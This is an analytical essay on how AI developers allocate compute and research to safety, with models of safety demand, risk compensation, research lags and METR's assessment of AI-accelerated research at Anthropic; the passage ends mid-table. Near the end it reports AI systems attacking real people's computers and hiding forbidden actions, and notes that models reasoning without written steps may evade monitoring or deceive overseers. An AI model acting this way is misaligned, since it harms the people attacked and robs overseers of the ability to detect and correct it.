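Capability research depends heavily on computing power, so how a developer divides its chips shows its priorities better than a count of papers does. The best public figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026. About 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research between 13 and 20 July went to safety, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Within the research that AI systems carried out themselves, the safety share was about 12 percent.

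Anthropic describes 6 percent as a cautious estimate. The estimate excludes work that improves both safety and capability, and the computing power used to screen customers' requests. According to IT之家, the company also says that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a leading model. A safety team might therefore make up much more than 6 percent of the research staff and still use only 6 percent of the chips. The larger problem is that the figure covers one week at one company, so it shows no trend, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the share was 3 percent or 12 percent a year earlier.

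In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team that would work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported that OpenAI had never delivered the 20 percent. Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the pledged amount was fixed, so it would have become a smaller share of the company's computing power as the total grew. If a company's computing power triples every year, an amount that equals 20 percent of it today will equal about 2 percent in two years.

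A more recent figure of 20 percent at OpenAI refers to monitoring rather than research. In August 2026 the company said that new safety monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power it needed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Monitoring is a running cost, and it can reduce risk a good deal, much as European power companies cut emissions with plants they already owned.

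Publication counts are a poor substitute for figures on computing power. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) used a language model to sort the titles of 378 publications from three developers. The safety share had risen at OpenAI, risen slightly at Google DeepMind and fallen at Anthropic. Readers of Finke's post pointed out that the count had missed many of Anthropic's safety articles, which are on a separate site. They also noted that it leaves out most of the research that makes developers' best models more capable, because developers rarely publish it.

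### Capability over the same years

Epoch AI combines many tests of AI systems into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, though the scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 154. A year later, Epoch's newsletter reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

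Developers also measure capability by how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's results in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* after OpenAI had released its own, and both companies' models have steadily improved. This measure leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks such as solving science problems and writing code. Epoch AI links the faster progress since 2024 partly to that second stage, so the measure could miss much of that progress.

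The computing power used to train the most advanced models grew four- to fivefold a year up to 2024, according to Epoch AI. The leading developers' total computing power is also growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, a larger share than a year earlier.

The table puts these growth rates side by side.

| Measure | Period | Multiplied each year by |
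|---|---|---|
| Safety papers, narrow definition | 2020–2025 | 2.1 |
| Safety papers, wide definition | 2022–2025 | 1.5 |
| Technical safety staff | 2022–2025 | 1.3 |
| Computing power to train leading models | to 2024 | 4 to 5 |

Paper counts are not directly comparable with computing power, and a fourfold increase in computing power does not make a model four times as capable or as dangerous. But the table shows why a developer can say its safety research is growing very fast even when its priorities have not changed. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power for research, triples that amount every year and always gives safety 6 percent.

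| | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All research | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 |
| Capability research | 94 | 282 | 846 | 2,538 |
| Safety research at 6% | 6 | 18 | 54 | 162 |
| Safety research if it has to grow ninefold each year | 6 | 54 | 486 | 4,374 |

Safety research grows 27-fold in three years without any increase in its share. The last row applies the earlier illustration of level risk, in which each doubling of capability required four times the safety knowledge, so each tripling requires nine times as much. If computing power were a fair measure of both capability and safety knowledge, the company would have to devote 18 percent of its computing power to safety after one year, 54 percent after two, and more than 100 percent after three.

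The last row shows that a constant share is enough only if safety researchers become much more productive, or if risk rises far more slowly than computing power. It is not a forecast that safety research will run out of computing power. Computing power is not a fair measure of safety knowledge, since a good idea may need very few chips.

### What safety researchers work on

Three topics account for 72 percent of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has 761 of the 2,182 papers. Red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, has 422, and methods of training models to behave as intended have 398.

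As the field has grown, papers that aim to understand models have fallen from 56 percent of safety research in 2020 to 33 percent in 2025, while papers about attacking, defending, restricting or testing models have risen from 18 to 60 percent. The 2020 shares are based on only 34 papers. Research on understanding models still grew, from about 19 papers to more than 400. The most theoretical work barely grew, from about six papers in 2020 to eight in 2025.

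Research on attacks outnumbers research on defences. Over the six years there were 422 papers on red-teaming, compared with 124 on safeguards and 127 on making language models withstand attacks. An attack is easier to publish because one successful example proves that it works, whereas a defence has to hold against attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Attack papers can be very useful, because developers need to know about weaknesses before they can fix them. But they don't reduce the risk until somebody fixes the weakness, and in the meantime they may help attackers.

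Only 28 papers dealt mainly with controlling untrustworthy systems, deception by models, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Silva and Oduro see this as a striking gap in a field justified by the threat of catastrophe. Counting conference papers probably overstates the gap. Only 11 of the 28 were about tests for dangerous capabilities, yet McAleese lists 100 full-time staff at three organisations that specialise in testing: the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research. Such organisations can publish results in their own reports, and researchers may keep some findings about biological weapons secret.

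Some topics get little attention even under a wide definition of safety research. Chalkidis and Søgaard found about 10 papers on harm to people's thinking or mental health among about 18,000 published in 2025. None dealt with the loss of skills through overreliance on AI. They suggest that researchers prefer to study harms that the law already covers, that customers dislike or that are easy to measure. A developer gains when its chatbot makes fewer factual mistakes, but it loses business if it persuades people to use the chatbot less. Chalkidis and Søgaard say this explanation rests heavily on their impressions. Still, it fits the theory of directed technical change, in which research goes to the problems that buyers pay to solve.

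### When safety research is also capability research

Teaching a model to detect its own mistakes makes it both safer and more capable. Learning from human feedback, which Trout described as central to the most capable systems, also does both. Any estimate of the safety share of AI research depends on whether such work counts as safety or capability.

The choice of what to count as safety research can easily matter more than the trend. Suppose a developer uses 6 percent of its research computing power purely for safety and 10 percent for work that serves both safety and capability. Its safety share is 6 percent if only pure safety work counts and 16 percent if the shared work counts too. If the developer then redesigns a pure safety project so that it also improves the product, the share falls under the first rule, although the developer may be doing just as much for safety as before.

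*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition of capability research for laws or agreements that would limit it. Westover and Sheffield would count doubtful cases as capability research, because a company could otherwise avoid the limit by describing its work differently. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does as capability research, but they prefer to exempt narrow kinds of safety work so that companies can use their remaining computing power to make their systems safer.

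Their rule suits a limit on capability research but could mislead anyone who wants to know how research responds to danger. If rising danger led developers to do more work that serves both safety and capability, a strict count would show no response. Under a generous count, ordinary product improvement could be counted as a response to danger.

The figures may also become less reliable. A company gains little today by exaggerating its safety share, but if investors or regulators start to reward a high share, managers will have a reason to relabel other projects as safety research. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, therefore wants outside auditors to check regular reports on how much computing power goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers.

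Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how such reports could work. A company would record every job its chips run, including the hours used and the type of work, and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to cheat. That would be enough to confirm a large cut in capability research, such as the fall from 66 to 20 percent of all computing power in their hypothetical example. But if they mean 6 percentage points, the error would be as large as the safety share that Anthropic reported.

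### Danger, donors, cheap models and new labels

A rising share of safety papers is what induced innovation would predict, but at least three other things could have produced it.

Philanthropy is one of them. Many organisations on McAleese's list are charities or university groups, and some large donors made AI risk a priority years before the first widely used chatbots. Donations can still be a response to danger, even without customer demand, if donors give because models have become more dangerous. If they would have given the same amount anyway, they are supporting what Hicks called autonomous invention, and the totals do not separate the two kinds of giving.

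Research on language models also became cheaper. In 2020, few people outside the large companies could experiment with a leading model, but by 2025 a student could test dozens at little cost. Lower costs would increase all kinds of research on these models, whether or not anyone thought them dangerous, and the tenfold rise in generative AI papers suggests that they did.

Relabeling may explain some more of the growth. As AI safety attracts jobs and attention, researchers have reason to describe existing work as safety research. The rules for classifying attacks on image and language models can also add to the apparent growth. Silva and Oduro tried to limit the problem by keeping only papers for which safety was a main goal, but using a language model to classify abstracts cannot show whether the same research would have been done under another name.

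The timing doesn't show whether rising risk caused the growth in safety research. The number of safety papers rose most steeply between 2023 and 2024, from 160 to 580. Conferences accept papers months after researchers do the work, so much of this research must have begun before April 2024, when progress on Epoch's index sped up. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 fits better, but it made the dangers more visible, brought money into the field and made it easier to experiment with language models, all at about the same time.

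Nobody has yet estimated the elasticity of AI safety research with respect to danger, and a crude calculation shows how little can be inferred about it from the totals. Suppose danger rises in proportion to the computing power used to train leading models, and that this computing power quadruples every year. Silva and Oduro's figures for 2020 to 2025 then give an elasticity of 0.37 for the safety share, coincidentally close to Popp's 0.354 for energy. Using only their figures from 2023 onward gives 0.52, and Chalkidis and Søgaard's wider count gives 0.07. A different measure of danger would change all of these numbers.

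### How to estimate the response

A better study would compare dangers instead of following the field as a whole. Moscona and Sastry could isolate the effect of heat because the same summer damages some crops but not others. AI dangers also develop unevenly. Models might become much better at breaking into computers in one year and at helping with biological weapons in the next. If danger drives research, more researchers should turn to each problem after it becomes more dangerous.

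For each danger i and each half-year t, the study could estimate

log S(i, t) = e × log D(i, t − k) + danger effect + period effect + error

Here S is the amount of safety research on that danger, D is the measured danger k half-years earlier, and e is the elasticity. The danger effect accounts for some problems always attracting more research than others. The period effect removes anything that affects all safety research at once, such as larger conferences, more generous donors or cheaper models. If the danger from hacking doubled relative to the others and research on it then grew by 28 percent relative to the rest, e would be about 0.35.

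The measure of danger needs a true zero. The Epoch index lacks one, so its 20-point rise from 154 to 174 is not a 13 percent increase in capability. A better measure would be the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, in hours of skilled human work. The tests should also predate the research they are supposed to explain. Otherwise a danger could seem to grow only because more people had begun to study it.

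Several checks would help to rule out the other explanations:

- Research on a danger should not rise before the danger itself does. Moscona and Sastry ran a similar check when they looked at crop varieties from before 1980.
- The study should apply one definition to every year and sort papers by the problem they address, whatever name their authors give it. Attacks on image classifiers and on language models would then go into the same category.
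- Research by companies, universities and charities should be analysed separately. A response only among charities would suggest that donors drive the growth, while a response among companies would be better evidence that the signal reaches developers.
- The number of other AI papers in the same area would show whether the subject had simply become easier to study. If papers on using AI in biology grew as fast as papers on preventing biological weapons, danger would be a less likely explanation.

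Computing power would be a better measure of developers' effort than papers. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's view that computing power is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Audited reports like those Lifland proposes could show whether a developer moves chips to safety research after a worrying test result or an accident. The reports would have to break safety research down by danger, and they would take several years to provide enough data.

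A new law that covered only developers above a certain size could provide another test. Researchers could compare companies just above and just below the limit, as Calel and Dechezleprêtre did with the European carbon market. Their study had thousands of companies, but only a handful build the most capable AI systems. The comparison between dangers has the same weakness, because there may be only a dozen or so. Either study would probably produce a wide range of plausible elasticities at first.

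The result would also measure only the amount of research, so a paper that reveals a weakness would count as much as one that fixes it. To estimate an offset share, researchers would need to know whether harmful failures at a given level of capability became less common where more safety research was done. Fitzgerald's criticism of the crop study shows how hard this is to establish, even with decades of data.

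## Whether richer societies buy more safety

People want more safety when they face more danger, and they may also want more as they grow richer. As their wealth rises, an extra dollar adds less to their lives, while staying alive to enjoy what they have becomes more valuable. They may therefore spend a growing share of their income on safety even if their values never change. In theory, this spending could keep reducing a danger that economic growth creates.

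### Why safety can be a luxury

In *Life and Growth* (2016), Charles Jones asked what happens to economic growth when some inventions save lives and others threaten them. The answer depends on how fast marginal utility, the satisfaction from one more dollar of consumption, falls as consumption rises. Economists often assume marginal utility is proportional to c^(−γ), where c is consumption. Doubling someone's consumption then halves the value of an extra dollar to them if γ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2.

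Extra years of life don't lose their appeal in this way. A tenth car adds almost nothing for someone who owns nine, but another healthy year can be as good as the last. In his 2019 model, Aschenbrenner uses this formula for the value of a year of life, in years' worth of consumption:

value = u × c^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ)

The constant u reflects how much better it is to be alive than dead. When γ is 1, the formula becomes u plus the natural logarithm of c. The table starts everyone at a value of 4, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner later adopted as a rough figure for the present day.

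| Consumption compared with today | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 2 times | 3.4 | 4.7 | 9 |
| 4 times | 3.0 | 5.4 | 19 |
| 8 times | 2.7 | 6.1 | 39 |

With γ at 2, someone who becomes eight times as rich values a year of life almost ten times as highly relative to consumption. With γ at 0.5, the dollar value of a year of life still rises, but more slowly than income, so getting richer is no reason to spend a growing share on safety.

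Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several estimates of γ above 1 and use 1.5 themselves. Health care spending offers some support for a value above 1. Americans spent about 5 percent of national income on health care in 1960 and spend more than three times that share today. In NBER's *Research Summary* (2013), Jones suggests that much of the increase may be a by-product of growth, because life is increasingly one of the most valuable things people can buy. But patients who pay for treatment are buying their own survival, so the increase is weak evidence of what people will pay to protect strangers.

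The estimates of γ also have a weakness. Trammell points out in *Utility Growth and the VSL* that people's attitudes to financial risk show how much an extra dollar matters to them at one point in time, but not how much it will matter to richer people who can buy things that do not exist yet. If AI leads to many desirable new products, extra consumption may stay valuable for longer, and safety's share of spending may grow less than the table implies.

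Even if γ is high, people may respond to risk by slowing growth instead of doing more safety research. Jones finds that the best rate of consumption growth may be far below what is possible, and in some cases zero. In one version of his model, each new technology carries a small chance of killing everyone, and if γ is above 1, it is eventually best to stop developing technology.

### How danger could rise and then fall

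Aschenbrenner's 2019 model also covers a society that can choose what share of its workers and scientists to devote to safety, instead of keeping that share fixed. Demand for safety then depends on the remaining danger multiplied by the value of life.

Multiplying the risk by what people stand to lose offers a way around the earlier problem that research driven by residual risk alone cannot keep that risk constant. People with twice as much to lose will pay as much to remove a 1 percent risk as they once paid to remove a 2 percent risk, so the risk can fall while demand for safety stays the same.

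Aschenbrenner finds that if γ is high enough, and safety spending lowers danger at least as powerfully as consumption raises it, the share of people who produce ordinary goods falls towards zero. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls this shift a "pivot to safety". It can happen even if people have no special concern for future generations. If consumption raises danger moderately more powerfully than safety spending lowers it, danger may rise and then fall. If the difference is much larger, and research also has steeply diminishing returns, a catastrophe may be unavoidable.

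Trammell and Aschenbrenner simplified the model in 2024:

yearly danger = constant × A^α × x^β

Here A is the level of technology, which also sets the maximum people could consume, and x is the fraction of that maximum they do consume. They give up the rest for safety, by paying for protection or banning dangerous methods of production. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than α, so that a society could become safer by keeping its consumption constant and putting all its gains into safety.

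At first people are too poor to give up anything for safety, and danger rises with technology. Once they are rich enough, they start to make sacrifices, and danger eventually falls. It falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1.

In their numerical example, time starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. They chose the numbers so that the yearly danger is about 0.1 percent today and peaks around the middle of this century. Humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe from now on is about 65 percent. More than nine tenths of the remaining risk comes after the peak, because in the long run the danger falls by 0.4 percent a year and takes about 170 years to halve. Safety does not keep pace for the first hundred years: residual risk keeps rising, even though this society follows the policy it considers best.

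The example also gives a reason to want faster growth. If technology jumped forward ten years today, people would spend less time at dangerous levels of technology, and the chance of survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

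2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, takes this as a case against slowing down. But it also quotes a passage from the 2025 version that limits the conclusion. If the danger comes from trying out new technologies rather than from having them, running the experiments sooner may leave total risk unchanged. If running several experiments at once is more dangerous than running them in sequence, faster growth raises total risk. At least some AI risk comes from trying out new technologies, since a developer takes a new risk each time it trains and releases a more capable system.

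### Who decides in these models

Most of these results assume a planner, an imaginary decision-maker who weighs everyone's gains and losses and sets policy. Jones's slowdown, Aschenbrenner's rising share of safety spending, and the rise and fall of danger in his work with Trammell all depend on one. The planner may care little about the distant future, but cannot shift the losses from a catastrophe onto somebody else.

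Trammell and Aschenbrenner also have a model without a planner, in which danger depends only on the level of technology. In this model, faster progress cannot lower the chance of survival, but there is no mechanism that would make advanced technology safe. They call it a "blind hope" to rely on danger eventually falling as technology advances.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a case in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, however rich or endangered people are. Slow technological progress may then leave humanity some chance of survival, while faster progress makes catastrophe certain. They therefore reject the idea that their work is an argument against regulating AI. In their model, growth reduces danger mainly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

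Societies also have to become rich enough in time. At 2 percent growth, incomes take 35 years to double, whereas developers increased the computing power for leading models at least fourfold every year up to 2024. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad raised a related objection to an early draft. He objected that the draft assumed consumption drives the danger, when technology plausibly drives the most worrying risks.

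Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their later model answers Thorstad, since danger in that model depends directly on technology. But in the model the same technology also determines how much people can consume, so danger cannot get far ahead of wealth. In reality, AI could become very dangerous before it makes most people much richer, and the wealth effect would then come too late.

### What happened to pollution

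The idea of a danger that rises and then falls comes from research on pollution. In 1954 the economist Simon Kuznets suggested that inequality grows and then shrinks as a country develops. In the 1990s others found a similar pattern for pollution, which became known as the environmental Kuznets curve. Nancy Stokey showed in 1998 that rapidly falling marginal utility could produce such a curve, and Jones lists her work among the research closest to his own.

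The best-known evidence comes from Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger's *Economic Growth and the Environment* (1995), which compared measurements of city air and rivers in many countries. Most pollutants rose with income at first, then usually began to fall before income reached $8,000 a person in 1985 dollars. Grossman and Krueger thought this happened mainly because richer citizens demanded stricter rules, and that growth would not reduce pollution automatically.

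David Stern's *The Rise and Fall of the Environmental Kuznets Curve* (2004) disputed the general pattern. Income and emissions both drift over the decades, so a statistical analysis can find a relationship where none exists. The results also depend heavily on which countries are in the data. In 2001, Stern and Michael Common estimated that sulphur emissions start to fall at an income of about $9,000 a person when the data cover only rich countries, but above $100,000 when they cover the whole world. The higher figure was far beyond any country's average income in their data.

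The evidence is strongest for pollution that people can see or smell where they live. London's smog of December 1952 killed thousands of people, and Parliament passed the Clean Air Act in 1956. But local pollution readings can also fall because the pollution has moved elsewhere. Power companies built taller chimneys, which cleaned the air nearby but spread the sulphur over a wider area.

Carbon dioxide fits the curve much less well. It is invisible, it warms the whole planet wherever it is emitted, and most of the harm comes later. In 1995 Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Thomas Selden estimated that emissions per person would peak at an income of about $35,000 using one formula and more than $8 million using another. Emissions have since fallen in several rich countries, including Britain and the United States, but global emissions are still rising.

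Poorer countries can also adopt strict rules. China's sulphur emissions began to fall after about 2006, when the government pushed power stations to install scrubbers. The average person in China was then much poorer than the average American had been when US emissions peaked in the early 1970s. Stern noted that developing countries sometimes adopt rich countries' standards after only a short delay. This is good news for AI, because governments may not have to wait for wealth to change voters' priorities. But it also means that pollution may fall in a rich country because of a rule that a poorer country could have adopted too.

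Everyday AI failures are like smoke in a city because the people they harm can notice them and complain. Catastrophic AI risk is more like carbon dioxide, but countries can see the damage from warming grow over decades, while a large AI catastrophe might come without the warning of smaller ones first.

### How much economists would spend

Economists have estimated how much people should spend on safety, regardless of how much they will. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of about $10 million that American agencies place on a life when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year of the country's GDP per person. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

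In Jones's model, AI brings a one-time risk of extinction in ten years. The baseline risk is 1 percent, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable part. The model also assumes that people care only about their own lives. The table shows the best yearly spending under these assumptions and when one of them changes.

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP | Remaining risk |
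|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is avoidable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the avoidable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Even the best budget in the baseline offsets only a third of the risk. Nobody knows how effective the spending would be, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with a wide range of values. The best budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the runs. In another third it was zero, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. Jones chose the ranges himself, so these fractions are not the probability that spending is worthwhile.

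One percent of American GDP is roughly $290 billion a year. If each of the 1,100 or so people McAleese counted in AI safety cost $1 million a year, the total would be about $1.1 billion. That estimate leaves out many people and most spending on safeguards, but actual spending would have to be more than 250 times as high to reach one percent of GDP.

Jones's formula also implies that a market would spend less than the ideal amount, because a decision-maker who bears only part of the loss would act as if the risk were smaller. Someone who bears half of the loss would spend 8.3 percent of GDP instead of 15.8 percent. Someone who bears a fifth would spend nothing, because even the first dollar would save them less than a dollar. The $1 trillion developer in the earlier example bears at most a tenth. Jones writes that AI companies' actions clearly have "huge externalities" and asks whether governments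 should tax AI chips to fund safety research.

Growiec and Prettner reach an even higher figure in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They expect that an economy run entirely by AI could grow about as fast as computing hardware, or 20 to 30 percent a year. With γ at 1, their planner would give up 70 percent or more of each year's consumption to remove a 10 percent risk of extinction. The figure is so high because, at 25 percent annual growth, consumption would return to its old level in less than six years and people would go on to become extremely rich. With γ above 1, extra wealth matters less, and if the risk could not be cut to zero, the planner might prefer not to develop such AI.

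Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world invests alarmingly little in AI safety. The conclusion is reasonable even if their figure is far too high, since Jones gets a similar result assuming a much smaller risk and no growth explosion. Both calculations show what people would gain from spending more, but neither gives a reason to expect that they will spend more.

### When more safety leads to more risk

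Even when the money pays for better safety knowledge, developers may use part of the gain to take more risk. Economists call this risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously. Many later studies of everyday risks found little or no effect, but studies of NASCAR racing found a large one, perhaps because a little extra speed can win a race.

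Suppose an AI developer is deciding how powerful a system to release. Without the system, its prospects are worth 90. A system of power P adds P to that value, unless it causes a catastrophe, which leaves the developer with nothing. With current safety knowledge, the chance of a catastrophe is P percent, so the developer wants the highest value of

(1 − P/100) × (90 + P)

The best choice is a power of 5, with a 5 percent risk. Researchers then double safety knowledge, which halves the risk of any given system.

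| | Power of the system | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Before the research | 5 | 5% |
| After, if the developer releases the same system | 5 | 2.5% |
| After, if it can build nothing more powerful than 8 | 8 | 4% |
| After, if it can build anything it likes | 55 | 27.5% |

In the third row, the developer gives up more than half of the gain in safety. In the last row, the research makes a catastrophe more than five times as likely. The developer still benefits, because the expected value of its choice rises from about 90 to 105. Everyone else faces the higher risk whether or not they share in the gains.

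The size of the effect depends on how much developers are holding back. A company that already releases the most powerful system it can build cannot take more risk, so better safety knowledge makes its systems safer. A company that delays a release over safety concerns could take more risk by releasing sooner. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in alignment tests, and a technique that fixed those faults would probably have allowed the release. That would be a clear gain if the technique removed the danger, but if it removed only the faults that the tests could detect, the public might have been safer without the release.

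Early aeroplanes crashed so often that hardly anyone flew. As they became safer, many more people flew, and for a time more people died in crashes. Later improvements made flying very safe, partly because passengers gain so little from a reckless flight that airlines have no reason to offer one. AI developers may have much more to gain from taking risks, especially if a more powerful system could bring them enormous wealth or put them ahead of a rival.

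Some safety research instead gives developers a reason to hold back, because a better test may show that a system is more dangerous than they believed. Rules can also prevent risk compensation by limiting how powerful a system developers may release, so that new safety knowledge reduces the danger instead of encouraging them to release more powerful systems.

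## How long the response takes, and whether AI can shorten it

Wealth, fear and new laws may all lead to more safety research, but that research takes time to produce results. In Popp's estimates, energy inventors took almost five years on average to respond to a change in prices. Energy users could tolerate that delay because fuel prices do not keep doubling. When a danger grows quickly, research that would have been enough earlier can come far too late.

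### Five years behind a danger that doubles every year

Suppose the danger from AI doubles every year. Suppose also that research responds as strongly as anyone could hope, so that each doubling leads to enough new knowledge to halve the risk, but that this knowledge arrives five years later. The yearly doubling is only an example, because nobody has measured how fast the danger grows.

| Year | Danger without protection | Danger that the available knowledge can offset | Residual risk |
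|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 5 | 32 | 1 | 32 |
| 7 | 128 | 4 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 32 | 32 |

Residual risk climbs to 32 times its starting level and stays there for as long as the danger keeps doubling. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 0.1 percent a year, it rises to 3.2 percent. At that rate, the chance of a catastrophe over 20 years is 48 percent, compared with 2 percent without the lag.

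The damage depends on how many times the danger doubles during the lag. If the danger doubled every 20 years, a five-year lag would raise residual risk by 19 percent. If it doubled every year, the lag would have to shrink to three months to keep the increase that small.

### Harm that nobody can undo

A farmer who waits five years for heat-tolerant seed loses part of several harvests, but the seed protects every later harvest just as well as if it had come sooner. Delay does much more damage when the harm is permanent. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of disaster in each of the five years before protection arrives. If each disaster ruins one harvest, the farmer loses a quarter of a harvest on average during the wait. If a disaster ends farming for good, the 23 percent chance that one strikes before protection arrives means an average loss of about 11 of the next 50 harvests.

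Permanent harm also rules out trial and error. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, point out that science often corrects its mistakes by building on them until they fail. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and they gave up the idea only after experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity. That mistake harmed nobody, but if researchers wrongly conclude that a powerful AI system is safe, they may discover the mistake only after releasing it.

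Early accidents can help if people survive them and later accidents resemble them. AI developers have already had some survivable accidents. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) mentions AI systems that attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic's researchers now investigate what the models were "thinking" when they did so.

Those lessons may not carry over to stronger models. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so this kind of monitoring may catch less. A stronger model may also succeed in deceiving people where a weaker one would get caught. A long period without accidents could then mean that the danger has fallen or that the models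 have become better at hiding it.

### Chips that can change jobs overnight

The response might take less than five years in AI safety. When gas became expensive, specialists already working on clean energy supplied most of the extra clean patents, and new specialists take years to train. Computing power can be reassigned faster, because the chips that train more capable models can also run safety experiments. Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool", according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, so it could move a tenth of that pool to safety as soon as its managers decided to.

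AI systems can also do research themselves. If they are as useful for safety research as for capability research, every gain in capability also speeds up safety research, even if nobody has become more worried. The earlier formula for residual risk, R = C^a / S^b, shows how much this would have to achieve. Suppose safety knowledge S grows as C^g simply because better AI systems do more research. Then

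R = C^(a−bg)

and risk stays level if b times g equals a. With the earlier values, g has to be 2, which means that better AI alone would have to supply the whole fourfold increase in safety knowledge.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers automated alignment research central to the prospects for safe AI. He worries that AI will greatly accelerate capability research while safety still depends on "slow, scarce humans". The people working on safety would then probably run out of time unless developers restrained capability research.

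### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a testing organisation, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when the comparison includes other developers' models.

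METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying its release could help other developers move faster. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

Faster progress increases the risk from any given lag. If the danger grows with capability and starts to double every six months instead of every year, a one-year lag multiplies residual risk by four instead of two.

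AI must be speeding up the researchers by far more than a factor of two, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her calculation runs as follows:

1. Capability depends on both computing power and better methods. Growth in computing power did not speed up, so the improvement in methods must have become two to three times as fast.
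2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in researchers' work has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the necessary speed-up to perhaps ten times.

Cotra calls the result very uncertain, though Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. By the same reasoning, safety researchers who work ten times as fast with the same number of chips would make progress about three times as fast. If chips matter less in safety research, so that researchers' work counts for three quarters of the result, progress would be almost six times as fast. AI could therefore speed up safety research more than capability research, provided it is equally good at both.

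METR's assessment does not show how Anthropic divides its computing power between capability and safety. METR had planned to check this, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. The only public figure is Anthropic's own, which covers one week in July.

Even a company that watches for danger may recognise it late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thinks they may plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing only that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for progress dramatically accelerated by AI. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that the company had already crossed it. If METR is right,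 it can take months to notice that a danger has grown, even before any research begins.

### Which research speeds up first

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a forecast from January 2026, predicts that AI will make most areas of capability research ten times as fast before it does the same for safety research. It scores five areas of each from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores where AI can speed up the work more easily. The table gives the average scores for safety and capability.

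| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success or failure | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
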